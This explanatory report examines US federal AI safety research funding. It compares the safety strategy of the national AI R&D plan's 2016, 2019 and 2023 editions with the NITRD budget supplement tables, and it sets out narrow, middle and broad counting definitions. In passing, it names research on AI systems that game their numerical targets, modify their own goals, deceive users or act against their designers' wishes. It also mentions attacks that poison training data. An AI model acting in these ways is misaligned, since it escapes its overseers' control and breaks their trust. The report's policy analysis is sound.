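# US federal spending on AI safety research: what the national research plan promises and what the NITRD budget tables show

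## The research plan and the budget report

The National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan sets the aims of the artificial intelligence (AI) research that the US government pays for. The government first issued the plan in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. The plan groups its aims under numbered strategies, and the fourth has been titled "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" in every edition. The federal program for computing research also sends Congress an annual budget report with the amounts that agencies devote to AI.

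No official table shows how much money the plan's fourth strategy gets. The plan lists aims without amounts, and the budget report gives amounts by agency and technical subject, not by strategy. Anyone who wants the figure has to work it out from the two documents together, and it helps to know who writes them and what their categories mean.

### Who writes what

Both documents come from the part of the White House that handles science policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the President on science and helps the President's budget office review research budgets. OSTP also manages the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across federal departments through committees, subcommittees and working groups of agency officials. One subcommittee guides the Networking and Information Technology Research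 and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal research on computing, networking and software and dates to a 1991 law. A permanent staff, the National Coordination Office, supports the program.

The money belongs to the agencies that take part. They include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Department of Energy, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The latest budget report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), has lines for 24 agencies or parts of agencies, down to the National Archives with $0.2 million in 2024. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence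 services, is listed as a participant but has no line in the tables.

NITRD's part in the strategic plan is easy to miss because the plan's covers have carried different names. In June 2016 a National Science and Technology Council subcommittee on machine learning and AI asked NITRD for a plan. NITRD set up a task force with members from NSF, NASA, the National Security Agency and elsewhere, and by October it had finished the Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The latest edition, the Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), names a more senior body, the Council's Select Committee on AI. Its writing team had 27 members. Ten came from NIST, and three were the co-chairs of NITRD's working group on AI research, which also reports AI investments for the budget report, so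 the plan and the budget report had contributors in common.

### Three editions of the plan

The 2016 plan had seven strategies, covering long-term research, human-AI collaboration, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. The White House released the first update on June 21, 2019 (Wright, 2019, *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*), adding an eighth strategy on partnerships between government and the private sector. According to NITRD's web page on the update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), outside commenters had found every part of the 2016 plan still relevant but wanted more on partnerships and on making AI trustworthy. The May 2023 edition kept all eight strategies and added a ninth, on international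 collaboration.

The plan sets objectives for the executive branch as a whole, and none of its editions is a budget. The 2016 task force wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". Each agency pursues the objectives as its mission, legal powers and budget allow, so it can work on the safety strategy a great deal, a little or not at all without departing from the plan.

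The task force described the plan as a framework for finding gaps in AI science and tracking the federal investments meant to fill them. The first of its two recommendations was an implementation framework to help coordinate AI investments, consistent with Strategies 1 to 6, which include the one on safety. The budget report does not track investments by strategy, though that would have been a natural way to carry out the recommendation.

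### How to read a figure in the budget report

NITRD's annual report is formally a supplement to the President's budget request to Congress, so it is usually called the "budget supplement". It follows the government's fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The supplement can appear long after its budget. The President sent the fiscal 2026 budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, but the supplement is dated May 2026, seven months into that fiscal year.

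Agencies sort their computing research into Program Component Areas, or program areas, which are technical categories such as robotics or cybersecurity. There are currently 12, and NITRD reviews them from time to time and can change them to keep up with new technology and reflect the administration's priorities. The main tables, one for each fiscal year, list agencies down the side and program areas across the top. The AI column covers spending whose main emphasis is AI, which can be called core AI. Programs with a different main subject are counted in other columns even when part of their work is on AI, and a separate table gives the spending on that part.

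Each supplement covers three fiscal years, and the figures for the three years are at different stages. NIST's core AI funding is a small enough example to follow:

| Fiscal year | Stage | NIST core AI, $ millions | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Actual | 41.6 | Final funding for a past year |
| 2025 | Estimated | 47.1 | Funding as Congress appropriated it |
| 2026 | Requested | 47.8 | What the President asked for |

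The "actual" figure is NIST's final budget authority, which is the legal power to commit money, not the amount it paid out during the year. The last column of the supplement's summary table is headed "Proposed", which means the same as "requested".

Comparisons between years depend on the budget stage each figure comes from. NIST's core AI funding grew by about 13 percent between 2024 and 2025. The further 1.5 percent increase between 2025 and 2026 is the difference between what Congress granted and what the President requested, and Congress may have settled on a different amount. The National Science and Technology Council warns in the supplement that its 2026 figures may differ from final spending. It adds that actual and estimated amounts tend to be higher than requests in high-priority fields like computing research. A fall from an estimate to a request is therefore weak evidence of a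 cut, at least until the actual figure is available.

NIST also illustrates the larger difficulty, which is that the table doesn't show how much AI spending goes to safety. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models, so some of its $47.8 million for core AI presumably pays for work that belongs under the safety strategy. But the table gives only that total, which could be mostly safety work or hardly any.

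### Aims on one side, subjects on the other

The columns below list the plan's nine strategies and the supplement's 12 program areas, with some names shortened. Each column keeps the order of its own document, so entries on the same line do not correspond.

| Strategic plan, 2023: aims for AI research | Budget supplement, fiscal 2026: technical subjects |
|---|---|
| 1. Make long-term investments in AI research | Advanced communication networks and systems |
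| 2. Develop methods for human-AI collaboration | Artificial intelligence |
| 3. Address ethical, legal and societal implications | Human interaction, communication and augmentation |
| 4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Networked physical systems |
| 5. Develop shared datasets and test environments | Cyber security and privacy |
| 6. Measure and evaluate AI systems | Education and workforce |
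| 7. Better understand workforce needs | Electronics |
| 8. Expand public-private partnerships | R&D for high-capability computing systems |
| 9. Collaborate internationally | High-capability computing infrastructure and applications |
| | Intelligent robotics and autonomous systems |
| | Large-scale data management and analysis |
| | Software productivity, sustainability and quality |

The left column groups AI research by purpose, while the right column groups all federal computing research by subject, with AI as one of 12 entries. Research under any of the nine strategies can therefore be counted in the AI program area, where the amounts are combined, though some can also be counted in other areas. For example, a project to keep an attacker from taking over a delivery robot has a safety and security purpose, but its subject could be classified as AI, robotics or cybersecurity.

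A few program areas in the budget tables resemble strategies in the research plan but don't match them. "Education and workforce", for instance, covers education and training across all of computing, while Strategy 7 is about the workforce that AI research needs. Using the program area's budget as the figure for Strategy 7 would greatly overstate spending on the strategy.

The supplement's prose follows the plan much more closely than its tables do. It describes several "key focus areas" for each program area, and the six under AI are next-generation research, human-AI collaboration, security and resilience, datasets and testbeds, standards and evaluation, and partnerships. These recognizably correspond to Strategies 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, with some international work included under partnerships. The ethical and legal strategy has no focus area of its own. The security and resilience area covers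 research to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, along with defenses against manipulation and attack. This matches the safety strategy fairly well, so agencies evidently have a category close to the one a legislator would ask about.

But the budget report does not divide the AI column's money among the focus areas, which describe the kinds of work the money funds. Even an amount for that one focus area would not cover all spending on AI safety, because the descriptions of other program areas also include safety work. The cyber security and privacy entry puts particular emphasis on secure and resilient AI, and the robotics entry includes the physical safety and reliability of autonomous systems.

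### Where the plan stands now

The 2023 update is the most recent edition on the public record as of late August 2026. The current administration wants to replace it. On April 29, 2025, NITRD's coordination office, acting for OSTP, invited comments on how to rewrite what it called the previous administration's plan. The new plan was to cover federal research over the next three to five years. The office received 332 relevant responses by the May 29 deadline and later posted them with NITRD's *90 FR 17835* (2025), a page named for the notice's Federal Register citation.

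In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of policy measures for all parts of government that also promised the new research plan. The text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), assigns the research plan to OSTP and recommends that it "prioritize fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its output. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits, and robustness is the ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Much of what the safety strategy covers would therefore probably remain in a new plan, though perhaps under a different title and number.

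More than a year later, the plan had not appeared. OSTP did issue the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August 2026, but that document fulfills a separate requirement that OSTP submit a science strategy after each new National Security Strategy. It includes AI and autonomy as one of 15 critical technology areas, as Stan reported on August 20 in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). OSTP had still not issued its AI plan on that date. A week later, the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed progress on the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. It found that seven had a completed public output and that nobody outside government could verify the status of 33. Its account of what agencies had produced includes no new research plan.

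The delay affects what a safety figure would mean for each of the three years the supplement covers. Fiscal 2024 fell entirely under the administration that issued the 2023 update, so a figure for that year would compare agencies' spending with an aim set by the administration they served. Fiscal 2025 began under that administration and ended under the next. The 2026 request came entirely from the new administration, which has announced it will replace the plan, and the supplement presents that year's AI money as support for the AI Action Plan. A figure for 2026 could still be useful, but it would compare spending with an aim that the administration making the request had not adopted.

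## What the safety strategy covers

To count the money that goes to the safety strategy, one first has to decide which research belongs to it. The title, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", is broad enough to include both a better brake controller for a self-driving car and a proof that a program can never rewrite its own goals. The few pages of text below the title are more specific, so a definition has to start there. But that text changed between editions, mostly in 2023, and research that fitted the strategy in one year might not have fitted it a few years later.

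### The five topics of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council began the 2016 version by saying that people need assurance that an AI system will operate safely, securely and in a controlled manner before it goes into wide use. It gave four reasons why this assurance is hard to get. A system may work in surroundings with more possible states than anyone can test. If it keeps learning after its release, its behavior may become difficult to predict. The goals its programmers wrote into it may differ from what they intended, because human aims are hard to translate into computer instructions. Its performance can also depend heavily on its users, who respond in different ways.

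The first of the five research topics is explainability. Many AI methods, including deep learning (which uses many-layered neural networks), produce results without reasons, which is a problem for a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Some other techniques, such as decision trees, have explanations built in but are generally less accurate. The second topic is trust, which includes clear interfaces, proper training for operators, and systems that people can audit and take back control of when they want to.

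The strategy covers verification and validation as a single topic. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation establishes that it meets the user's operational needs. A delivery robot could pass verification but fail validation if it needs to climb stairs and its specifications don't mention them. The Council also wanted systems that could detect, diagnose and repair their own malfunctions, since designers can't foresee every condition a machine will meet when it operates independently for a long time.

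The strategy's discussion of defense against attack focuses on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can compromise an AI system. Attackers might contaminate the data it learns from, modify its algorithms, or subtly change an object so that the system misidentifies it. For example, someone might wear a prosthetic to fool a facial recognition system.

The last topic, long-term safety and value alignment, concerns systems that might eventually make substantial changes to their own software. The Council asked for four kinds of research on them:

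- monitoring that checks whether a system's behavior is still consistent with its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- value frameworks that provably resist self-modification

This is surprisingly specific for a 2016 government plan, and a reviewer could fairly easily match a grant proposal to one of the four.

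The examples in the 2016 text are less helpful than the topics. One is a NASA method for detecting abnormal readings in data from machinery, which NASA used to monitor the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version in a military transport plane and quickly recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Another example is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which AI agents analyzed and countered cyberattacks. In both cases AI makes an aircraft or a computer network safer, whereas the strategy's title refers to the safety of the AI system itself. A count based on the examples would include much predictive maintenance and network defense that a count based on the topics would leave out.

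### What the updates changed

In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council kept the five topics almost word for word and put a new passage in front of them. By then researchers had a clearer picture of how attackers could cause errors with specially designed inputs, make a system learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data, or recover private information from a trained model through model inversion. The Council conceded that technical solutions "remain elusive". It called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker, and for metrics and benchmarks to assess the safety of increasingly powerful systems. It also extended the strategy from design to the whole life of a system, including operation and monitoring after release.

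The 2019 edition lists recent agency efforts in support of the strategy, which makes it a useful official sample of what the strategy covers. Three of the entries are research programs, all meant to combat attacks on AI systems. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence in December 2018, and DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception two months later. The list has no research program on value alignment. The other entries are the Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles, which isn't research, and a Defense Department commitment to "leading in military ethics and AI safety". The list is hard to match to the latest budget tables because two of the three research programs belong to IARPA, which has no line in them.

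The 2023 edition substantially rewrote the strategy. Most of the 60-odd public responses the government received beforehand had touched on ethical questions or on safety and security. The National Science and Technology Council replaced the five topics with two lines of effort, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". It also defined the "safety" and "security" of the title, using a workshop report's definitions: safety means guarding against a system producing new harm, and security means monitoring a system's integrity.

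The research described under the two headings is a better guide to what to count than either definition. "New harm" could include an unfair loan decision as easily as a car crash, which would bring much of the research on AI ethics into the safety strategy. Taken literally, "monitoring a system's integrity" would leave out building defenses, although the pages that follow describe that work as needed.

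The main concern under "Building Safe AI" is how to test systems that can behave differently from run to run or that nobody can fully explain, and how much testing is enough. The suggested research includes formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as specified, and new programming languages for more robust AI. It also includes tests of large systems assembled from many AI and conventional parts, which can fail even when each part works properly. The Council wanted researchers outside a few well-funded groups to have access to the largest models, so that more people could work on the models' safety.

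"Securing AI" keeps the earlier material on attacks and adds red teaming, in which trusted partners act as attackers. It also covers the supply chain. Developers rely on only a few tools to build and deploy AI systems, so an attacker who compromised one could reach many systems. Oddly, the need for metrics of "goal alignment" appears in this half of the strategy and not in the half about safety.

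The table compares the three versions.

| Research | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Separate topic | Unchanged | Mostly under Strategy 3, on ethics |
| Trust | Separate topic | Unchanged | Mostly under Strategy 2, on human-AI collaboration |
| Verification and validation | Separate topic, with self-diagnosis and repair | Adds safety metrics and the whole life of a system | Part of "Building Safe AI"; adds systems with many parts, drops self-repair |
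| Defense against attack | Separate topic | Adds model inversion and provable guarantees | One of the two lines of effort; adds red teaming and the supply chain |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | Separate topic with four kinds of research | Same four kinds, plus a general call for containment methods | One paragraph on risks; the four kinds of research are gone |

The last row is the strangest, because the 2023 version of the strategy describes more alarming risks than anything in the 2016 version but drops the description of what research might be needed. Only the 2023 version mentions existential risk, which it associates with the development of artificial general intelligence "through self-modifying AI or other means". It also describes specification gaming, where a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task behind them. The Council added only that the risks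 are hard to quantify and need more research. A project on value learning matches the 2016 text directly, but to place it under the 2023 text, a reviewer has to argue that it would reduce one of the risks.

Suppose NSF awarded a five-year explainability grant in 2021. The grant would have fallen under the safety strategy until May 2023 and mainly under the ethics strategy after that, even if the research stayed the same. If agencies had reported spending by strategy throughout, this editorial change alone could have lowered the safety figure in 2023.

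### Overlaps with other strategies

Even within a single edition, the safety strategy overlaps with fundamental research (Strategy 1), ethical and social implications (Strategy 3), and standards and evaluation (Strategy 6).

The fundamental research pages of the 2023 edition include work to make large AI models more reliable and more resistant to adversarial attacks, which would fit into Strategy 4 as written. They also call for theory about what AI systems can and cannot do, which they describe as critical for using the systems safely. That is also true of a great deal of other computer science. For example, a proof that some class of algorithms can't solve a certain problem might one day prevent an accident, though the mathematician who wrote it may never have thought about accidents.

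Safety and ethics have overlapped in the plan since its first edition. In its 2016 discussion of ethical AI, the National Science and Technology Council described a design in which a separate monitor assesses whether the main system's actions are legal and ethical. It also described an alternative that relies on safety engineering to keep the system from harming people. AI safety researchers would recognize both as part of their field, but the plan puts them under Strategy 3.

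DARPA's program on explainable AI, for example, fits two strategies. The National Science and Technology Council cited it in 2019 under Strategy 3, but "Improving explainability and transparency" was the first of the five topics under Strategy 4. Assigning the program only to Strategy 3 would leave it out of the safety figure, while counting it in full under both would make the strategy totals add up to more than the government had spent. The Council seems not to have minded such duplication, since it listed the Defense Department's commitment on military ethics and AI safety under both strategies, with a cross-reference.

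Standards are hard to separate from safety because testing is central to both. The 2016 plan lists ten areas that need AI standards, two of which are safety and security. The entry for software engineering includes standards to "monitor and control emergent behaviors", a difficulty also described under Strategy 4. By 2023 the safety strategy described standard-setting as critical and referred readers to Strategy 6 for details. A benchmark that measures how easily an attacker can fool an image classifier belongs to both strategies, while one that measures only the classifier's accuracy under normal conditions belongs to Strategy 6.

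### The wording of 2025 and 2026

The current administration's documents divide the subject differently. In the May 2026 budget supplement, the closest counterpart to Strategy 4 is the National Science and Technology Council's focus area on the security and resilience of AI systems, which has no dollar figure of its own. The two only partly overlap. Besides work on interpretability, controllability and steerability, the focus area includes "countering AI-driven cyber threats", which would cover a filter that catches scam emails written by a chatbot. Such a filter protects people from someone else's use of AI but doesn't make an AI system safer. The focus area's description doesn't mention verification and validation, value alignment or long-term risk, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in the supplement's entry for the AI program area. It does appear in the entry for networked physical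 systems, which has a focus area called "Safety and security" and another that emphasizes "assured autonomy", meaning autonomous systems that people have good grounds to rely on.

Some of what Strategy 4 covers also falls under other AI focus areas. The focus area on next-generation research includes making AI more robust, the one on human-AI collaboration includes reducing the risks of AI technology, and the one on standards and evaluation includes test protocols and metrics. If Congress obtained an amount for "Security and resilience of AI systems", that amount would therefore include some work outside the safety strategy and omit some work inside it.

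The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes safety research more narrowly and clearly. In the text archived by AGORA, the White House observed that technologists understand large language models in general terms but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. That can make a system unpredictable, and therefore hard to use in defense or other settings where lives are at stake. The White House made interpretability, control and robustness a priority for the promised research plan and recommended a DARPA program on all three, in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security weaknesses. Evaluation has its own part of the Action Plan, as it has its own strategy in the research plan.

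Since 2023, the stated reason for federal AI safety research has shifted from preventing harm toward making AI dependable enough for national security. This probably matters little for counting the spending, because the same experiment on a model's inner workings could serve either purpose. The research subjects have been fairly stable. The White House science strategy of August 2026 includes "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security" in its appendix of critical technologies, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended in its comments on the new research plan that agencies fund robustness, reliability, interpretability and explainability. Almost any definition of the safety strategy would include understanding AI systems, controlling them and defending them from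 attack. Definitions differ on fairness, general reliability and long-term risk.

Keyword searches won't settle what counts as safety research, because words like "alignment" have several meanings. In the 2016 plan, value alignment means that a system's goals match those of the people it serves. In the Action Plan, the White House asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the budget supplement, standards and evaluations are supposed to keep AI technologies "aligned with national priorities". A search for the word would return all three, but only the first is clearly safety research.

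### Three definitions for counting

The official texts disagree about what counts as AI safety research, so a spending estimate needs more than one definition. This report uses a narrow, a middle and a broad definition, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

Throughout this report, work counts only if a federal agency is paying for research or development, which excludes regulation, guidance and the everyday use of AI. The research must also concern the safety or security of an AI system itself. This excludes NASA's fault detection and the Cyber Grand Challenge, although the 2016 text includes both, as well as defense against criminals who use AI. Whether a project counts depends on the purpose given in its description, regardless of the words in its title.

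Under the **narrow** definition, a project counts as AI safety research if its main aim is to keep AI systems under human control and pursuing the goals people intend. This includes value learning, preventing specification gaming, containment, and methods for overseeing or steering a system that might otherwise act against its designers' wishes. Interpretability research counts if its purpose is to detect or correct unintended goals or behavior. Defense against outside attackers doesn't count. The definition draws on the long-term topic in the 2016 plan, the long-term risks in the 2023 plan, and the recent interest in control. It is useful to readers mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI, but it leaves out most of what the safety strategy covers.

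The **middle definition** covers research whose main aim is any of the safety or security work described under Strategy 4 in the 2016, 2019 or 2023 edition. Besides everything in the narrow definition, this includes explainability, verification and validation, robustness, protection from attack, supply-chain security, and methods for testing whether a system is safe or secure. Explainability is included even though the 2023 edition moved most of it elsewhere, because two editions had it under Strategy 4 and the 2026 focus area has interpretability in the equivalent place. Research on trust counts if it helps people notice a system's errors or take back control, but not if it only makes the system more pleasant to use. This definition best answers the question of what the safety strategy receives.

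Under the **broad** definition, safety or security can be one of several stated aims. It also includes work on trustworthy AI from the neighboring strategies, such as making large models more reliable, reducing biased or harmful output, and developing standards for auditing AI systems. It still excludes general datasets, workforce training, and research that only makes AI more accurate or efficient. The last exclusion departs from the 2023 text, which mentions accuracy and functionality among the safety and security concerns about large models. Without that exclusion, nearly all AI engineering would qualify, and the safety figure would be hard to distinguish from the total for AI.

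Applied to research named in the official documents, the definitions give these results:

| Research | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DARPA's program on robustness against deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| DARPA's program on explainable AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing biased or harmful output from generative AI | No | No | Yes |
| Standards for auditing AI systems | No | No | Yes |
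| NASA's fault detection for machinery | No | No | No |

For projects with several aims, the narrow and middle definitions count the whole grant if safety is the main aim and none of it otherwise. The broad definition counts the whole grant if safety is one of the aims. A robotics grant for faster movement, better grip and safe operation around people therefore counts only under the broad definition. Counting all of it overstates how much pays for safety, which is acceptable because the broad figure is meant as an upper limit.

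Reviewers will still disagree about some projects, probably most often about interpretability. One team might study a model's inner workings to find out whether it is deceiving its users, and another might use the same methods to help analysts understand its answers. The first project meets the narrow definition, and the second meets only the middle one. By default, an interpretability project whose description gives no purpose counts under the middle definition but not the narrow one.

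## Reading the AI spending tables

An estimate of safety spending has to start from total AI spending, since most research that meets any of the three definitions falls within it. A reader has to add figures from different tables in the May 2026 budget supplement to get a total for 2024 or 2025. The sum for 2024 is $3.9 billion. In the previous edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), the total for the same year was $3.0 billion. (NAIIO was the White House's National AI Initiative Office.) Both figures are official, so anyone who quotes an AI total needs to know which edition it comes from and what the agencies counted.

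### The 12 program areas

The supplement's main tables use abbreviations as column headings. The table below explains them and gives the National Science and Technology Council's actual figures for fiscal 2024, in millions of dollars. The last column is the part of each area's money that agencies identified as AI research.

| Program area | What it covers | All spending | AI part |
|---|---|---|---|
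| ACNS: communication networks | Wireless, optical and quantum networks | 877.0 | 82.0 |
| AI: artificial intelligence | Research with AI as its main emphasis | 2,237.0 | 2,237.0 |
| CHuman: human interaction | Interfaces, assistive technology, work shared by people and computers | 700.3 | 219.7 |
| CNPS: networked physical systems | Computers that sense and control physical equipment | 215.9 | 32.5 |
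| CSP: cyber security and privacy | Protection of systems, data and users | 745.9 | 151.1 |
| EdW: education and workforce | Computing education and training | 313.5 | 51.1 |
| ENIT: electronics | Chip design, materials and testing | 888.3 | 3.9 |
| EHCS: R&D for high-capability computing | New kinds of supercomputer | 548.8 | 103.5 |
| HCIA: high-capability infrastructure | Running supercomputers and writing software for them | 1,897.4 | 204.7 |
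| IRAS: robotics and autonomous systems | Robots, drones and automated vehicles | 500.2 | 50.4 |
| LSDMA: large-scale data | Collecting, managing and analyzing large datasets | 1,937.0 | 690.3 |
| SPSQ: software | Making software cheaper, safer and easier to maintain | 356.9 | 85.1 |

Agencies counted 36 percent of the data area as AI but only 10 percent of robotics, which is surprisingly low for an area that includes autonomous systems.

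The AI area dates from the fiscal 2020 budget request. In February 2019 the White House issued Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a standard way to account for AI research spending. NITRD then worked with agencies to create the area. The first report to use it came out that September, with 11 program areas, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019). Electronics became the twelfth area in the fiscal 2022 report. NITRD intends the areas to be used for comparing budgets from year to year, but changes like these make comparison harder.

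### Adding up a total

The total for a year is core AI plus the AI-related part of the other program areas, which is known as the AI crosscut. In millions of dollars:

| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI crosscut | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **Total AI** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

The National Science and Technology Council does this addition only for 2026, where it gives the result as just over $2.8 billion.

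Leaving out the crosscut can change the direction of a trend as well as its size. NIST's core AI funding rises slightly between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request, but its AI total including the crosscut falls from $55.5 million to $54.1 million.

Readers used to earlier editions can easily misread the crosscut table. Until 2024, the AI table began with the AI column, followed by the other areas, so each row's total was the full AI figure. The 2026 version omits the AI column, so its totals cover only the crosscut. A reader comparing the final totals in the two editions would find $2,977.5 million for 2024 in one and $1,674.3 million in the other, and might conclude that almost half the money had disappeared.

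Another mistake is to count money twice. NITRD's overall total, which was $11.2 billion in 2024, already includes the crosscut, so the two shouldn't be added together. AI made up about 35 percent of that total. Funding for the National AI Research Institutes, which are mostly university-based centers led by NSF, can also be counted twice because earlier editions listed it in a separate table. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) added $98 million for the institutes to the AI area's 2023 total. That total probably already included the money, since the National Science and Technology Council later cited spending on the institutes as a reason for growth in NSF's AI column.

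The total also excludes classified programs and, like the rest of the supplement, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. DARPA has no row in the crosscut table, although it reports hundreds of millions of dollars under cybersecurity and electronics. In 2024 the Council partly attributed a planned cut in DARPA's data spending to the end of several AI programs, so DARPA had apparently funded some AI research under data spending without reporting it as AI.

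### The series since 2020

The table gives the first request for each year and a later figure, in millions of dollars. The later figures include supplemental funds, explained below. An asterisk marks requests that cover only nondefense agencies.

| Fiscal year | First request | Later total | Nondefense part | Stage of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5* | Not public | 1,436.6 | Actual |
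| 2021 | 1,502.5* | 2,453.9 | 1,778.9 | Actual |
| 2022 | 1,670.2* | 2,576.9 | 1,730.4 | Enacted |
| 2023 | 2,647.3 | 3,206.6 | 2,545.9 | Actual |
| 2024 | 3,085.8 | 3,911.3 | 3,105.7 | Actual |
| 2025 | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 | 3,336.8 | Estimated |
| 2026 | 2,822.8 | None so far | | |

The National Science and Technology Council warned in its *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021) that the supplement's AI figures were comparable only with others that NITRD had reported. The scope of AI was newly defined in 2019, so AI figures from before then are not comparable.

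The largest break in the AI figures comes from the addition of defense spending. The first AI figure left it out because defense agencies didn't release the details. Federal Budget IQ noted that Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer and now the director of OSTP, had said in a speech that defense AI investment was nearly $1 billion. The December 2021 edition included some defense money from other program areas, but the AI column was still blank for DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department.

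Both filled it in for the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (November 2022), with figures going back to 2021. Defense added $656 million to the 2021 AI total, before supplemental funds. Coverage was still uneven. The Army reported no AI research for 2021 and $75.3 million for 2022, which probably reflects a change in reporting more than a sudden start.

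This change led to a misleading claim about safety. NITRD's overall request rose by $1.8 billion in that edition. In her cover letter to Congress, then OSTP director Arati Prabhakar wrote that the increase emphasized the administration's commitment to "robust, safe, secure, and privacy-preserving machine learning", as well as to equity. But in its budget section the Council attributed the increase to the Defense Department and DARPA reporting AI spending, and to DARPA also reporting electronics. Agencies had already been spending much of this money before they began to report it in these columns.

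The nondefense column is the safest one for comparing spending over a long period. Its total rose 75 percent between 2021 and 2024, but more than half of the increase came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. NIH's figures depend heavily on how much of its data and software work it counts as AI, and that has changed a great deal.

### Requests and supplemental funds

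Agencies have usually ended up with more AI money than the President first requested. The first request for 2023 was $2,647.3 million. A year later, the enacted figure was $2,949.2 million plus $48.6 million in supplemental funds, and the actual figure was $3,206.6 million. This doesn't hold for every agency. The Biden administration requested $84.8 million in core AI funding for NIST in 2025, including money for a new AI initiative, but the May 2026 estimate for that year is $47.1 million.

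The size of the 2026 cut depends heavily on the baseline. Total AI spending in the 2026 request is 33 percent below the 2025 estimate, with the largest cuts at NIH and NSF, but only 15 percent below the 2025 request. Comparing the two requests is better for judging what the two administrations wanted, though agencies may have counted AI differently for each.

Percentages in the supplements' text also need checking. In 2022 the Council said its nondefense request had risen about 5.9 percent, from $1,670.2 million to $1,844.2 million. The correct increase is 10.4 percent. Rounding the amounts to $1.7 billion and $1.8 billion first gives the published figure. The 2024 edition has the same problem, reporting an increase of 6.5 percent that should be 7.5 percent. The 2021 edition gives one AI total as "$1,534.4 billion", a thousand times too much.

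"Supplemental funds" are money that Congress provides outside the regular annual appropriations, such as the pandemic relief that some agencies reported for 2020 and 2021. Earlier editions put this money in separate rows, marked with an "S" after the year. The May 2026 edition includes it in the main figures and gives the amounts in footnotes. Core AI includes $78.3 million in supplemental funds in 2024 and $104.9 million in 2025, of which $100 million went to the Defense Department (listed as "DOW", for Department of War). The crosscut also includes supplemental funds, but the footnotes don't specify how much of that money was for AI. The 2026 request has no supplemental funds.

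Different editions can also list the same supplemental money under different years. The November 2024 edition lists $47.5 million for the Food and Drug Administration in 2023 and $4.9 million in 2024. The May 2026 edition lists the same two amounts in 2024 and 2025. They are probably the same funds, moved one year later. The series above takes 2023 from the earlier edition and 2024 from the later one, so it probably counts the $47.5 million twice. That amount is small compared with the total, but larger than NIST's entire core AI budget for 2024.

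### Why the 2024 total rose by $0.9 billion

The November 2024 edition listed $3,013.2 million for AI in fiscal 2024, including $2,977.5 million in enacted funding and $35.7 million in supplemental funds. The actual figure in the May 2026 edition was $898.1 million higher. The National Science and Technology Council does not explain the increase, but comparing the two editions by agency shows which agencies' figures changed. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

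| Agency | November 2024 edition | May 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 193.4 | 407.5 | +214.1 |
| NIH | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 388.6 | 483.3 | +94.7 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health | 50.6 | 135.6 | +85.0 |
| All others, net | 717.8 | 789.9 | +72.1 |
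| **Total** | **3,013.2** | **3,911.3** | **+898.1** |

Most of the change at NSF looks like extra money. The agency's total for all computing research in 2024 rose by $249 million between the two editions, slightly more than its AI figure did. That fits the Council's general explanation that agencies fund more proposals in high-priority fields than they planned.

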